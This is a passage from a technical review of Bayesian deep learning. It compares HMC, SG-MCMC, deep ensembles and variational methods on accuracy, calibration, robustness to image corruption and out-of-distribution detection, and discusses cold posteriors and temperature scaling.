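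The CIFAR-10 experiments use a prior variance of 1/5, which gives a trajectory length of $\tau \approx 0.702$. At a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 steps, each requiring a gradient over the whole training set.

The network was a ResNet-20 with filter response normalisation. Its smooth activation function raised the acceptance rate. The team trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images so that each of the 512 TPU chips could hold exactly 80. They left out data augmentation because random crops would change the energy surface from one step to the next.

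The experiment used three chains with different random starts, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240, for a total of 720 networks. The whole run took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of SGD, while the SGD baseline trained for 500 epochs. Each sample took about an hour, so each 290-sample chain took about 12 days.

### Results at the standard temperature

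All the methods below used the same images and no augmentation. "Agreement" is the share of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. "Total variation" is the average amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn the method's prediction into HMC's. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
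|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| SG-MCMC without momentum | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| SG-MCMC with momentum | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 |
| SG-MCMC with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |
| The same with preconditioning | 87.46% | 90.96% | 0.111 |
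| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |

In this comparison, HMC had the lowest NLL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the IMDB film reviews. ECE was similar for most methods, with SGD the worst. Izmailov and colleagues published these results as bar charts without printed values. In a shorter CIFAR-10 run of 50 iterations, HMC's NLL was 0.331.

The standard posterior clearly does not fail here. But the result gives little evidence that errors in SG-MCMC caused the problems at $T = 1$, because SG-MCMC with cyclical steps was just as accurate as HMC. Both samplers do well at $T = 1$ once augmentation is off. The preconditioned version, which Wenzel and colleagues used, was two points behind, so its errors may have contributed. Mean-field inference was three points behind, which fits the evidence that treating weights as independent is harmful in itself.

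HMC's advantage comes entirely from averaging. A single HMC network tends to predict worse than one trained by SGD, and it is often overconfident. On some test images, the probability given to the true class swings between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one sample to the next. If seven networks in ten give the true class 0.99 and the other three give it 0.01, the average is a reasonable value of about 0.70.

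The same mechanism may explain why the prior's scale made little difference. A wider prior favours more confident networks, but once their probabilities are close to 0 or 1, widening it further changes almost nothing. In runs of 40 samples on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a very narrow prior reduced accuracy, while every variance the team tried still beat SGD. The shape of the prior also mattered little on IMDB:

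| Prior on IMDB | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 86.9% | 0.304 | 0.024 |

These results count against the view that ordinary Gaussian priors ruin the posterior, at least for these networks.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested temperatures of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 on IMDB, drawing 40 samples from one chain at each. Accuracy and NLL were best at $T = 1$, while slightly lower temperatures improved ECE. At $T = 1$, HMC beat both SGD and a deep ensemble on all three measures. The cold posterior effect that Wenzel and colleagues found on IMDB therefore probably came from their sampler or its settings.

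### Did the chains converge?

No test can prove that a sampler has found every important region of the posterior. Separate chains can at least show whether the answer depends on the starting point. Izmailov and colleagues used the standard convergence check, called $\hat{R}$. For three long chains, their formula reduces to

$$\hat{R} \approx 1 + \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of the three chain averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}}.$$

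An $\hat{R}$ of 1 means that the chains agree. About 91 per cent of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB had an $\hat{R}$ below 1.1. This limit is fairly generous. If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each chain, the three chain averages can have a standard deviation of about 0.05 and still pass. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* used a stricter limit of 1.01.

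Most individual weights also passed the check, but some had very large values on it, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. That need not affect predictions, because swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, consider checks on weights uninformative for this reason. They add that checks on predictions can also mislead, by favouring chains that all make similar predictions.

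Other evidence suggests that each chain explored widely. With the same amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. Three samples from the same chain appeared to lie on separate peaks in the plane through them, so the chain had not stayed on a single Gaussian-shaped peak. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose slowly over roughly the first 50 iterations and then levelled off.

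Still, one chain and the other two chose different classes for 6 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, which is a lot when the error rate is about 10 per cent. HMC estimated the posterior's predictions much better than earlier methods, but not exactly.

### What the result leaves open

SGD's 83.44 per cent is a poor score for a ResNet-20. Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network, trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images, reached 92.22 per cent, about 2.6 points more than HMC. Leaving augmentation out for every method is fair if the aim is to compare averaging with optimisation. The regularisation was also better matched than in the 2020 study, since SGD's tuned weight decay corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, only a factor of two below HMC's. But the comparison does not show that HMC would beat the usual way of training image classifiers.

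The deep ensemble is a stronger baseline than one SGD network because, like HMC, it averages the predictions of several networks. HMC scored 1.15 points higher than the ensemble, but even a single HMC chain used about 800 times as many epochs.

Izmailov and colleagues left HMC with data augmentation to future work. One could fix the augmented copies in advance, as Nabarro and colleagues did with eight per image. The energy surface would then stay the same throughout the run, but the run would take about eight times as much computation. Until someone tries this, it remains unknown whether near-exact inference would remove the cold posterior effect where it is strongest.

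HMC did well on CIFAR-10 at $T = 1$, but the temperature sweep used IMDB, so a colder posterior might have done even better on CIFAR-10. The SG-MCMC runs without augmentation suggest otherwise, since cooling to $T = 0.1$ made their results worse. On MNIST digits, HMC with a small fully connected network had nearly the same accuracy at $T = 1$ and $T = 0.001$, but the standard posterior performed much worse than the colder one on noisy images.

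Nobody has run HMC on ImageNet. ImageNet has about 31 times as many training images as the CIFAR-10 subset, so a chain of the same length would take more than a year on the same hardware, and a larger network and larger images would add to that. The small-scale results are only indirect evidence about ImageNet. $T = 1$ worked for both the ResNet-20, which had about 7 weights per training image, and the IMDB network, which had more than 100 per review. A 50-layer ImageNet network has roughly 20 per image, so having more weights than images should not by itself make $T = 1$ fail. But ImageNet training normally uses augmentation, which none of these HMC runs tested.

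### Starting the chains from trained networks

Most of the progress since 2021 has come from starting chains at networks that ordinary training has already fitted. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, trained a deep ensemble and ran a short chain from each member. Their sampler moves the particle at constant speed:

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left[\frac{\nabla \log p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dW\right].$$

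Here $u$ is the direction of travel, $d$ is the number of weights and $\eta$ sets the strength of the random noise $dW$. The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes any push along $u$, so the gradient and the noise can change the particle's direction but not its speed. In the limit of small steps, the positions follow the standard posterior for any value of $\eta$.

The method omits HMC's accept-or-reject check. In a larger network, each trajectory tends to have a larger energy error, so keeping the same acceptance rate requires smaller steps. Sommer and colleagues adjust the step size to keep the energy error low, and accept a small bias. Izmailov and colleagues' shorter runs give this approach some support. With the check turned off, a tenfold increase in step size raised the CIFAR-10 NLL only from 0.331 to 0.341, though a fiftyfold increase raised it to 0.895.

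Each chain takes 60,000 steps with two gradients per step. Those 120,000 gradients would produce fewer than two HMC samples on CIFAR-10. On small regression datasets, training and sampling together took about twice as long as training the ensemble alone. The largest image model was a convolutional network with 61,706 weights, trained on FashionMNIST. Sampling raised the ensemble's accuracy from 91.8 to 92.5 per cent and lowered its NLL from 0.227 to 0.216.

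This sampler still needed the full dataset at every step. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) switched to small batches and let the batch noise replace $\eta\,dW$. They proved that this preserves the posterior in the limit of small steps if the noise is equally strong in every direction, and distorts it otherwise. Real batch noise is uneven, so they rescaled each weight by the estimated noise in its gradient.

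Rescaling removes only part of the bias. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven noise, it cut a measure of bias from 0.245 to 0.038, while full gradients gave 0.0001. Large networks also need a check that cancels any step with an unusually large energy error. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10 per cent, the same as random guessing.

The method was tested on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, using eight chains, and on a vision transformer with 22 million weights, using four. The transformer classified Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 13,000 photographs. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is computed from the averaged prediction.

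| Method | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy | NLL | Transformer on Imagenette, accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95% | 0.303 | 76.88% | 0.986 |
| SG-MCMC with momentum | 91.04% | 0.291 | 75.78% | 0.784 |
| SG-MCMC with cyclical steps | 91.40% | 0.258 | 76.38% | 0.782 |
| Microcanonical, small batches | 91.35% | 0.260 | 77.32% | 0.771 |

Sampling improved the NLL of both ensembles. The microcanonical sampler and the older cyclical one performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10, so the choice of sampler mattered less there than whether to sample. On Imagenette, raising the step size from 0.15 to 0.2 cut the microcanonical sampler's accuracy from 77.3 to 70.2 per cent.

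The baselines were not especially strong. Sampling the ResNet-18 took about 10 per cent more computation than training it, so an ensemble with twice as many members would have been a fairer comparison. A single ResNet-18 reached only 85.4 per cent accuracy, against 94.03 per cent with SGD in Shen and colleagues' experiments, which suggests it was trained without data augmentation.

The formulas contain no temperature and scale each batch gradient up to the full dataset, so the intended target is the posterior at $T = 1$, with a prior variance of 1. The chains may not have reached it, because the amount of randomness depends on the batches, and a short chain that starts at a good network may stay near that network even if the full posterior contains many worse ones. The team varied the step size, the batch size and the guardrail but not the temperature, so the experiments don't show whether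 cooling would have improved the predictions.

### Sampling only near a trained network

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, deliberately kept each chain near its start. They averaged the weights from the last epochs of training to get $w^*$, and then sampled from

$$p^*(w) \propto p(w \mid D)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|w - w^*\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right).$$

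The extra factor acts as a second Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights $w^*$. With $\rho^2 = 1/50$, as in the FashionMNIST test, any weight is unlikely to move more than a few tenths from its trained value. Since $w^*$ comes from the same training labels, the method uses those labels twice. Its target is therefore narrower than the standard posterior, even though the formula contains no temperature below 1.

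The sampler goes through the batches in random order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the error. Under assumptions that include a bowl-shaped energy surface, Paulin and colleagues prove that halving the step size cuts the remaining error to a quarter. Sampling ran for 40 epochs after 20 epochs of training. In 16 repetitions with four chains each, $\hat{R}$ for the training loss was close to 1. This shows good convergence to the narrowed distribution, which is much easier to sample than the one Izmailov and colleagues used.

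Calibration improved clearly over ensembles of the same size on FashionMNIST, face photographs and chest X-rays, and accuracy improved slightly. On FashionMNIST, two SG-MCMC methods that targeted the whole posterior did worse with the same starting points and number of epochs. They also simulated the motion less accurately, so the narrower target may not explain the difference.

### The 2026 case for sampling

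Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling has reached "computational parity" with optimisation and should become the main approach to Bayesian neural networks. The parity applies only to the sampling phase. Each chain first needs a trained network, so the total compute is roughly double that of ordinary training, and an eight-chain ensemble takes about as much compute as training 16 networks. This is still far less than HMC requires.

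Prediction remains computationally demanding because every stored network has to process each new image. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can be up to 1,000 times as demanding as using one network, even with parallel hardware. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network, and describe sampling as an approximate method that makes fewer assumptions than competing methods.

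Their claim that sampling outperforms other Bayesian approximations needs some qualification. In the single-network comparison on CIFAR-10, a Laplace approximation was slightly more accurate than the best sampler (89.2 against 88.6 per cent), though its NLL was worse (0.45 against 0.35). IVON's settings probably did not suit the task, because its NLL of 1.62 was very far from Shen and colleagues' results.

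Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood "rather than a flawed target distribution", but the likelihood is part of the target distribution. If the likelihood gives augmented images too little weight, the posterior at $T = 1$ is the wrong target for those images, and a better sampler will not correct that.

The largest image model in their survey has 73 million weights. On CIFAR-10, Paulin and colleagues' method gave it an NLL of 0.31, compared with 0.56 for a single network with averaged weights. Larger models have generally come with looser approximations to the standard posterior:

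| Sampler | Largest image model | Weights | Distribution sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | Standard posterior at $T = 1$, with an accept-or-reject check |
| Microcanonical, full dataset | Convolutional network, FashionMNIST | 0.06 million | Standard posterior at $T = 1$, with a small bias |
| Microcanonical, small batches | Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Nominally $T = 1$, with an unknown bias from batch noise |
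| Symmetric batches | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Posterior narrowed around trained weights |

The strongest evidence that the standard posterior predicts well still comes from the 2021 HMC runs, on a network about a hundredth the size of those used for ImageNet.

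## Are the resulting probabilities better calibrated than those of cheaper methods?

On ImageNet, averaging over a Bayesian posterior clearly improves calibration over a single network, but adjusting that network's outputs with one fitted number improves it at least as much. The Bayesian average is still slightly better in accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL). On corrupted images, the closest available approximation to the exact posterior was less accurate than a deep ensemble, and sometimes less than one ordinary network.

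### The cheaper methods

Temperature scaling divides a finished classifier's logits $z_k$ by one fitted number $s$, which gives the probabilities

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/s}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/s}}.$$

Guo and colleagues chose $s$ to minimise the NLL on held-out images, and setting the derivative to zero shows what this achieves. With $m$ held-out images, the best $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_{y_i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_k p_k(x_i)\,z_k(x_i).$$

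The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is the average logit of a class drawn from the classifier's predicted probabilities. In an overconfident classifier, the right side is too large, and raising $s$ lowers it until the two sides match.

Temperature scaling needs no retraining and adds almost no computation per prediction. But it applies the same divisor to every image, so it does little to separate the images a network gets wrong from the ones it gets right. With two classes, it cannot change how the images rank by confidence.

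A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as one network for both training and prediction. *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) calls ensembles a gold standard because they perform well when the test data differ from the training data.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but the forward passes it averages share most of their weights, so their predictions differ less than those of separately trained networks. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also lists sensitivity to the dropout rate as a weakness, and *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that dropout is generally less accurate than a deep ensemble.

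SWAG is a Bayesian approximation that takes little compute. It fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through late in training, then averages the predictions of networks sampled from that Gaussian. Like a Laplace approximation, it covers only the area around one solution.

### What a fair comparison requires

Temperature scaling uses labelled images held out from training. Bayesian methods usually need such images too, to choose the prior variance, the starting width or the posterior temperature. If only the Bayesian method is tuned on them, the comparison favours it. The ImageNet results for VOGN and IVON have this problem, since both had lower ECE than an SGD network without temperature scaling.

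The averaged prediction should also get its own divisor, because averaging lowers confidence. In the earlier example of three networks classifying a photograph, the networks' top probabilities were 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, an average of 0.77, but the averaged prediction's top probability was only 0.55. If the individual networks are well calibrated and the averaged prediction is more accurate than they are, it is underconfident, and a divisor below 1 corrects this.

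A fair comparison also has to give each method equal computation. Averaging 64 draws from IVON's distribution takes 64 times as much computation per image as running one network, and an ensemble could use the same amount.

*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a fair test of averaging. It compares several ways of predicting from the ResNet-50 networks that Shen and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with IVON. Every method with fitted corrections used the same held-out images. "Coverage" in the table is the largest share of images the classifier can classify with an error rate of at most 1 per cent.

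| Prediction from IVON's distribution | Relative time | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.89 | 0.035 | 23.7% |
| Mean weights, temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 0.013 | 23.5% |
| Average of 2 draws | 2.0 | 76.4% | 0.91 | 0.012 | 22.2% |
| Average of 4 draws | 4.0 | 76.9% | 0.89 | 0.016 | 23.0% |
| Variance propagation | 2.9 | 77.5% | 0.86 | 0.014 | 23.8% |

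These results show why ECE alone can mislead. The average of two draws has the best ECE in the table, but also the lowest accuracy and the worst NLL. The mean network appears overconfident. Noise in the weights flattens its probabilities, and with two draws the lower confidence happens to match the lower accuracy.

More draws raise accuracy and lower confidence further. In Shen and colleagues' own test of these networks, 64 draws gave 77.46 per cent accuracy and an NLL of 0.869, both better than with two or four draws. But the ECE was 0.022, almost twice as high as with two draws, presumably because the average had become underconfident. Choosing the number of draws by ECE would therefore select two draws, which gave the worst predictor.

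### Results with and without temperature scaling

On ImageNet, temperature scaling cut the mean network's ECE from 0.035 to 0.013, with a single pass per image. IVON's 64-draw average had an ECE of 0.022, so it is better calibrated than the mean network only when the mean network isn't scaled. The average still beats the scaled mean network by about 0.01 in NLL and 0.2 points in accuracy.

IVON also produced the mean network, so that comparison measures the benefit of averaging but not of variational training. Shen and colleagues' separately trained SGD network had an NLL of 0.917. Scaling would probably not lower that to IVON's NLL, since scaling lowered the NLL of IVON's mean network by only about 0.01.

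Variance propagation, Wieczorek and colleagues' own method, got more out of the same distribution. Instead of drawing weights, it carries a mean and a variance for every signal through the network. For one weight $w$, one input $x$ and a bias $b$, all independent, the output $wx + b$ has

$$\text{mean} = \mu_w\mu_x + \mu_b, \qquad \text{variance} = (\mu_w^2 + \sigma_w^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\mu_x^2 + \sigma_b^2.$$

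Treating the signals as independent causes errors that build up from layer to layer. The method corrects these errors by multiplying the variance at key layers by factors fitted on the held-out images. It had the best accuracy and NLL in the table, so IVON's variances contain some useful information that temperature scaling of the mean network misses. However, it also fits many more numbers than temperature scaling.

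Results on smaller datasets were mixed. Wieczorek and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a larger one on CIFAR-100, both with IVON.

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NLL | ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 79.9% | 0.63 | 0.069 | 87.2% | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Mean weights, temperature scaling | 79.9% | 0.58 | 0.011 | 87.2% | 0.47 | 0.028 |
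| Average of 4 draws | 79.3% | 0.61 | 0.012 | 87.5% | 0.46 | 0.020 |
| Variance propagation | 80.3% | 0.56 | 0.009 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 0.019 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging four draws gives better NLL and ECE than the mean network, but it is worse on every measure once the mean network is temperature-scaled. On CIFAR-100, averaging remains slightly better after scaling. It also raises coverage at 1 per cent error from 51.9 to 56.0 per cent, a kind of gain that temperature scaling rarely provides. On ImageNet, averaging four draws gives no such gain.

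These two transformers used a tempered likelihood, at a temperature of about 0.01, so their posterior was not the standard one. Their formulas set the data count to 3.5 million for CIFAR-10 and 5 million for CIFAR-100, but each dataset has 50,000 training images, so each image counted at least 70 times on CIFAR-10 and 100 times on CIFAR-100. The team had also tuned the training settings for averaged predictions and for ranking images by confidence, which favours the Bayesian methods on coverage.

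Deep ensembles gain more from averaging but take more training. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer three times on ImageNet, after pretraining on a larger version of the dataset, and averaged the three networks' predictions.

| Method on ImageNet | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.67% | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 80.67% | 0.71 | 0.01 |
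| Ensemble of three | 82.19% | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble of three, temperature scaling | 82.19% | 0.65 | 0.01 |

(Lafage and colleagues label the ECE as a percentage, but chance variation alone would exceed 0.01 per cent on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, so the values must be fractions.)

The single transformer was already well calibrated, and averaging worsened the ECE but improved every other metric. Temperature scaling then brought the ECE back down. A less compute-intensive variant, which packs several small networks into one, reached only 79.23 per cent accuracy with an NLL of 0.78, worse than the single network, so the gain from ensembling here depended on using full-sized members.

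In the same study, Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the ordinary network at labelling every pixel of a driving scene. It roughly tripled the ECE, raised the NLL from 0.18 to 0.21 and lowered accuracy.

Neither study tested SWAG or a Laplace approximation on ImageNet. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, compared their method with ten baselines on CIFAR-10, including SWAG, dropout and temperature scaling. They report an ECE of 0.010 for their method and between 0.044 and 0.102 for the baselines. However, their method includes temperature scaling, while SWAG and dropout presumably ran without it, since temperature scaling is listed as a separate baseline. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how SWAG would perform with temperature scaling.

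### Accuracy on corrupted images

A temperature fitted on ordinary photographs may be wrong for blurred or noisy ones, and changing the temperature cannot restore lost accuracy. One might expect Bayesian averaging to help more here, because networks that agree on familiar images can disagree on strange ones. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five intensities. They used the same networks as in their main HMC comparison, all at $T = 1$ and trained without augmentation.

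| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 83.44% | 71.04% | 12.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% | 11.1 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 76.99% | 11.5 |
| SG-MCMC without momentum | 89.32% | 78.80% | 10.5 |
| SG-MCMC with cyclical steps | 89.63% | 76.43% | 13.2 |
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% | 18.7 |

HMC was the most accurate method on ordinary images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. Averaged over all corruption intensities, it matched a single SGD network, and at high intensities it did worse. On the most heavily pixelated images, which people could still recognise easily, HMC classified 44 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the single network.

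SG-MCMC with cyclical steps matched HMC's predictions more closely than the version without momentum, but was less robust. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good performance on corrupted images may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

### Why the exact posterior is sensitive to noise

Weights that the training images never constrain explain much of this. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the MNIST digits, whose corner pixels are always black. In a fully connected network, each first-layer weight multiplies one pixel. If that pixel is zero in every training image, the weight has no effect on predictions for those images, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior is also independent across weights, the weight's posterior is the same as its prior.

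Suppose the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise raises 100 such pixels from 0 to 1. In each sampled network, this adds 100 random weights to a hidden unit's input, which shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. If a ReLU unit's input was $-1$ before the noise, its output was zero, but with the noise its output becomes positive in about 16 per cent of the sampled networks. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes unused weights towards zero, so the same noise has hardly any effect.

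The error remains after averaging. The random shifts average to zero, but the ReLU passes positive inputs and blocks negative ones, so the unit's average output rises from 0 to about 0.08. In a linear regression, the shifts would cancel and the average prediction would equal the MAP prediction.

Pixels that are always black are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels always had the same value, the data would constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which would keep the prior's spread. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the same happens with any linear relation among the inputs that holds throughout the training set. In convolutional networks, this applies to the small patches that the first layer's filters see. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and random noise breaks that pattern, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves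 it. This is consistent with the results, in which noise harmed HMC much more than shifts and rotations did.

They also tested the mechanism directly by adding noise to MNIST images along chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least hurt HMC but barely affected the MAP network. Along the 50 directions in which the images vary most, the two methods were similarly robust.

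The same mechanism may hurt when there is little training data, because a few images leave many directions unconstrained. With 50 MNIST digits, HMC reached 53.4 per cent accuracy and the MAP network 66.4 per cent, but with 1,000 digits both reached about 90 per cent.

A deep ensemble avoids the problem because each member is roughly a MAP solution, with its unused weights near zero. SWAG and dropout also stay close to ordinary training. Mean-field inference can greatly understate the variance of a combination of weights that the data don't constrain, and this error may help it here.

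### A prior that narrows the unused directions

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that is narrow wherever the training images do not vary. They centre the inputs $x_i$ on zero and compute their covariance,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $w^{(1)}$ holds the weights leading into one unit of the first layer, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the images have variance $v$, the weights have a prior variance of $\alpha v + \epsilon$. For a pixel that is always black, only $\epsilon$ remains. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the random shift in the earlier example would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

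The prior, called EmpCov, uses the training images but not their labels, so it avoids the double counting that affects priors fitted to labels. In convolutional networks, its covariance comes from image patches. EmpCov made HMC more robust to most corruptions and competitive with an ensemble of ten, in tests with a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Changing the shape of an independent prior to a Laplace or a Student-t did not solve the problem.

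Even with EmpCov, HMC did worse than the MAP network when the researchers changed the contrast of CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST with a convolutional network, EmpCov alone helped little, and the researchers had to add another prior that restricts the sum of each filter's weights. EmpCov can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit in the training images but not in the test images. These pixels varied a lot across the training images, so EmpCov gave their weights a wide prior. A fully connected network was 87.0 per cent accurate with EmpCov, compared with 90.8 per cent with the ordinary Gaussian prior.

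### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier can also use low confidence to flag images that belong to none of its classes. The usual measure of how well this works is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers as unfamiliar images.

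| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC did slightly better than the ensemble but much worse than the specialised methods on SVHN. ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input image. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Ray and Srivastava cite a finding by Kamoi and Kobayashi that this distance works well because it uses information that doesn't help classify images. Class probabilities probably leave out such information, so averaging them over more networks won't recover it.

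The random weights that reduce HMC's accuracy on noisy images may help it here. If the sampled networks respond differently to an SVHN image, their averaged confidence falls. This is useful when none of the classes is right, but it is a mistake for a noisy photograph of a cat, which still belongs to one of them.

On ImageNet, Lafage and colleagues' ensemble of three transformers detected unfamiliar images slightly better than a single network. The AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.788 for unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet and from 0.908 to 0.921 for those that do not. Temperature scaling reduced the ensemble's ECE but made its confidence a worse signal of unfamiliarity, lowering the AUROC to 0.780 and 0.912 and undoing most of the gain.

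### Effects of a lower posterior temperature

Cooling the posterior has mixed effects on calibration for ordinary images. It improved ECE in Wenzel and colleagues' sampling experiments but often worsened it for Laplace approximations. Temperature scaling can correct much of the added calibration error afterwards, so accuracy and NLL are better measures of whether cooling has helped.

Cooling should help on noisy images by narrowing the distribution of the unused weights. With a Gaussian prior, the variance of these weights at temperature $T$ is $T$ times the prior variance, so $T = 0.01$ reduces their standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's. In Izmailov and colleagues' test on noisy MNIST digits, SGD was nearly 60 per cent accurate under strong noise, while individual HMC networks at $T = 1$ were about 20 per cent accurate. At $T = 0.001$, the HMC average was about as robust as SGD.

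The benefit did not extend to corruptions in general. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried $T = 0.01$ on the full sets of corruptions for MNIST and CIFAR-10, average accuracy barely changed. Accuracy improved on some kinds of noise but fell on brightened and striped MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, the colder posterior was also significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

The CIFAR-10 test may understate the effect of cooling because the cold posterior had a wider prior, with a variance of 1/3 rather than 1/100. An unused weight therefore had a standard deviation of about 0.058 in the cold posterior and 0.1 in the standard one, a much smaller difference than the temperature suggests. On MNIST both priors had a variance of 1/100, so a difference in priors cannot explain why the average barely improved there.

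Izmailov and colleagues tested detection of unfamiliar images only at $T = 1$. Cooling would probably weaken any advantage that comes from disagreement among the sampled networks, because they become more alike as the temperature falls. In mean-field approximations, a temperature tuned on familiar images also shrinks the variance on unfamiliar ones, where it may already be too small.

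## Choosing and running a Bayesian method in a deployed image classifier

A team deploying a Bayesian image classifier must choose a posterior temperature and how many networks to run for each image. It can train the classifier from scratch, but starting from an ordinary trained network is usually much easier.

### Choosing a temperature on held-out images

The direct way to choose a temperature is to train a separate model at each of several temperatures and compare their predictions on labelled images not used in training. IVON took 30 hours on eight GPUs to train on ImageNet, so trying four temperatures would take 120 hours on the same GPUs.

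With IVON, a team can try many temperatures on one trained network without retraining. Its variances are $1/(n(h+\delta))$, so dividing the data count $n$ by $T$ after training multiplies every variance by $T$ and leaves the means unchanged. The result differs from training at temperature $T$, because noise during training also affects the means.

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, used this shortcut on a language model with about 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice science questions and tested it on college-level science and mathematics. The temperatures below are relative to the training temperature.

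| Temperature at prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 0.120 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 42.3% | 0.134 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | 42.9% | 0.121 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 42.8% | 0.119 | 1.28 |
| 0 (means only) | 42.4% | 0.131 | 1.29 |

Tuning the temperature for accuracy would select 0.2, while tuning it for negative log-likelihood would leave it at 1. The differences are small, given that the accuracies on individual subjects had standard errors of up to 2 points.

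*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* reports a similar trade-off between accuracy and calibration in a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Narrowing the posterior raised accuracy slightly but worsened calibration. Widening it a little did the reverse, and widening it too far made both much worse. Averaging the predictions of eight sampled networks gave the same accuracy as using the mean weights, 80.97 per cent, but lowered the NLL from 0.67 to 0.61, a benefit that a team measuring only accuracy would miss.

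If anyone will use the probabilities, NLL is a better target than ECE alone, because a poor predictor can still have a low ECE. The team should fit a separate output divisor for each posterior temperature before comparing NLLs. Otherwise, a posterior temperature may score better because it fixes overconfidence that a single divisor could have fixed.

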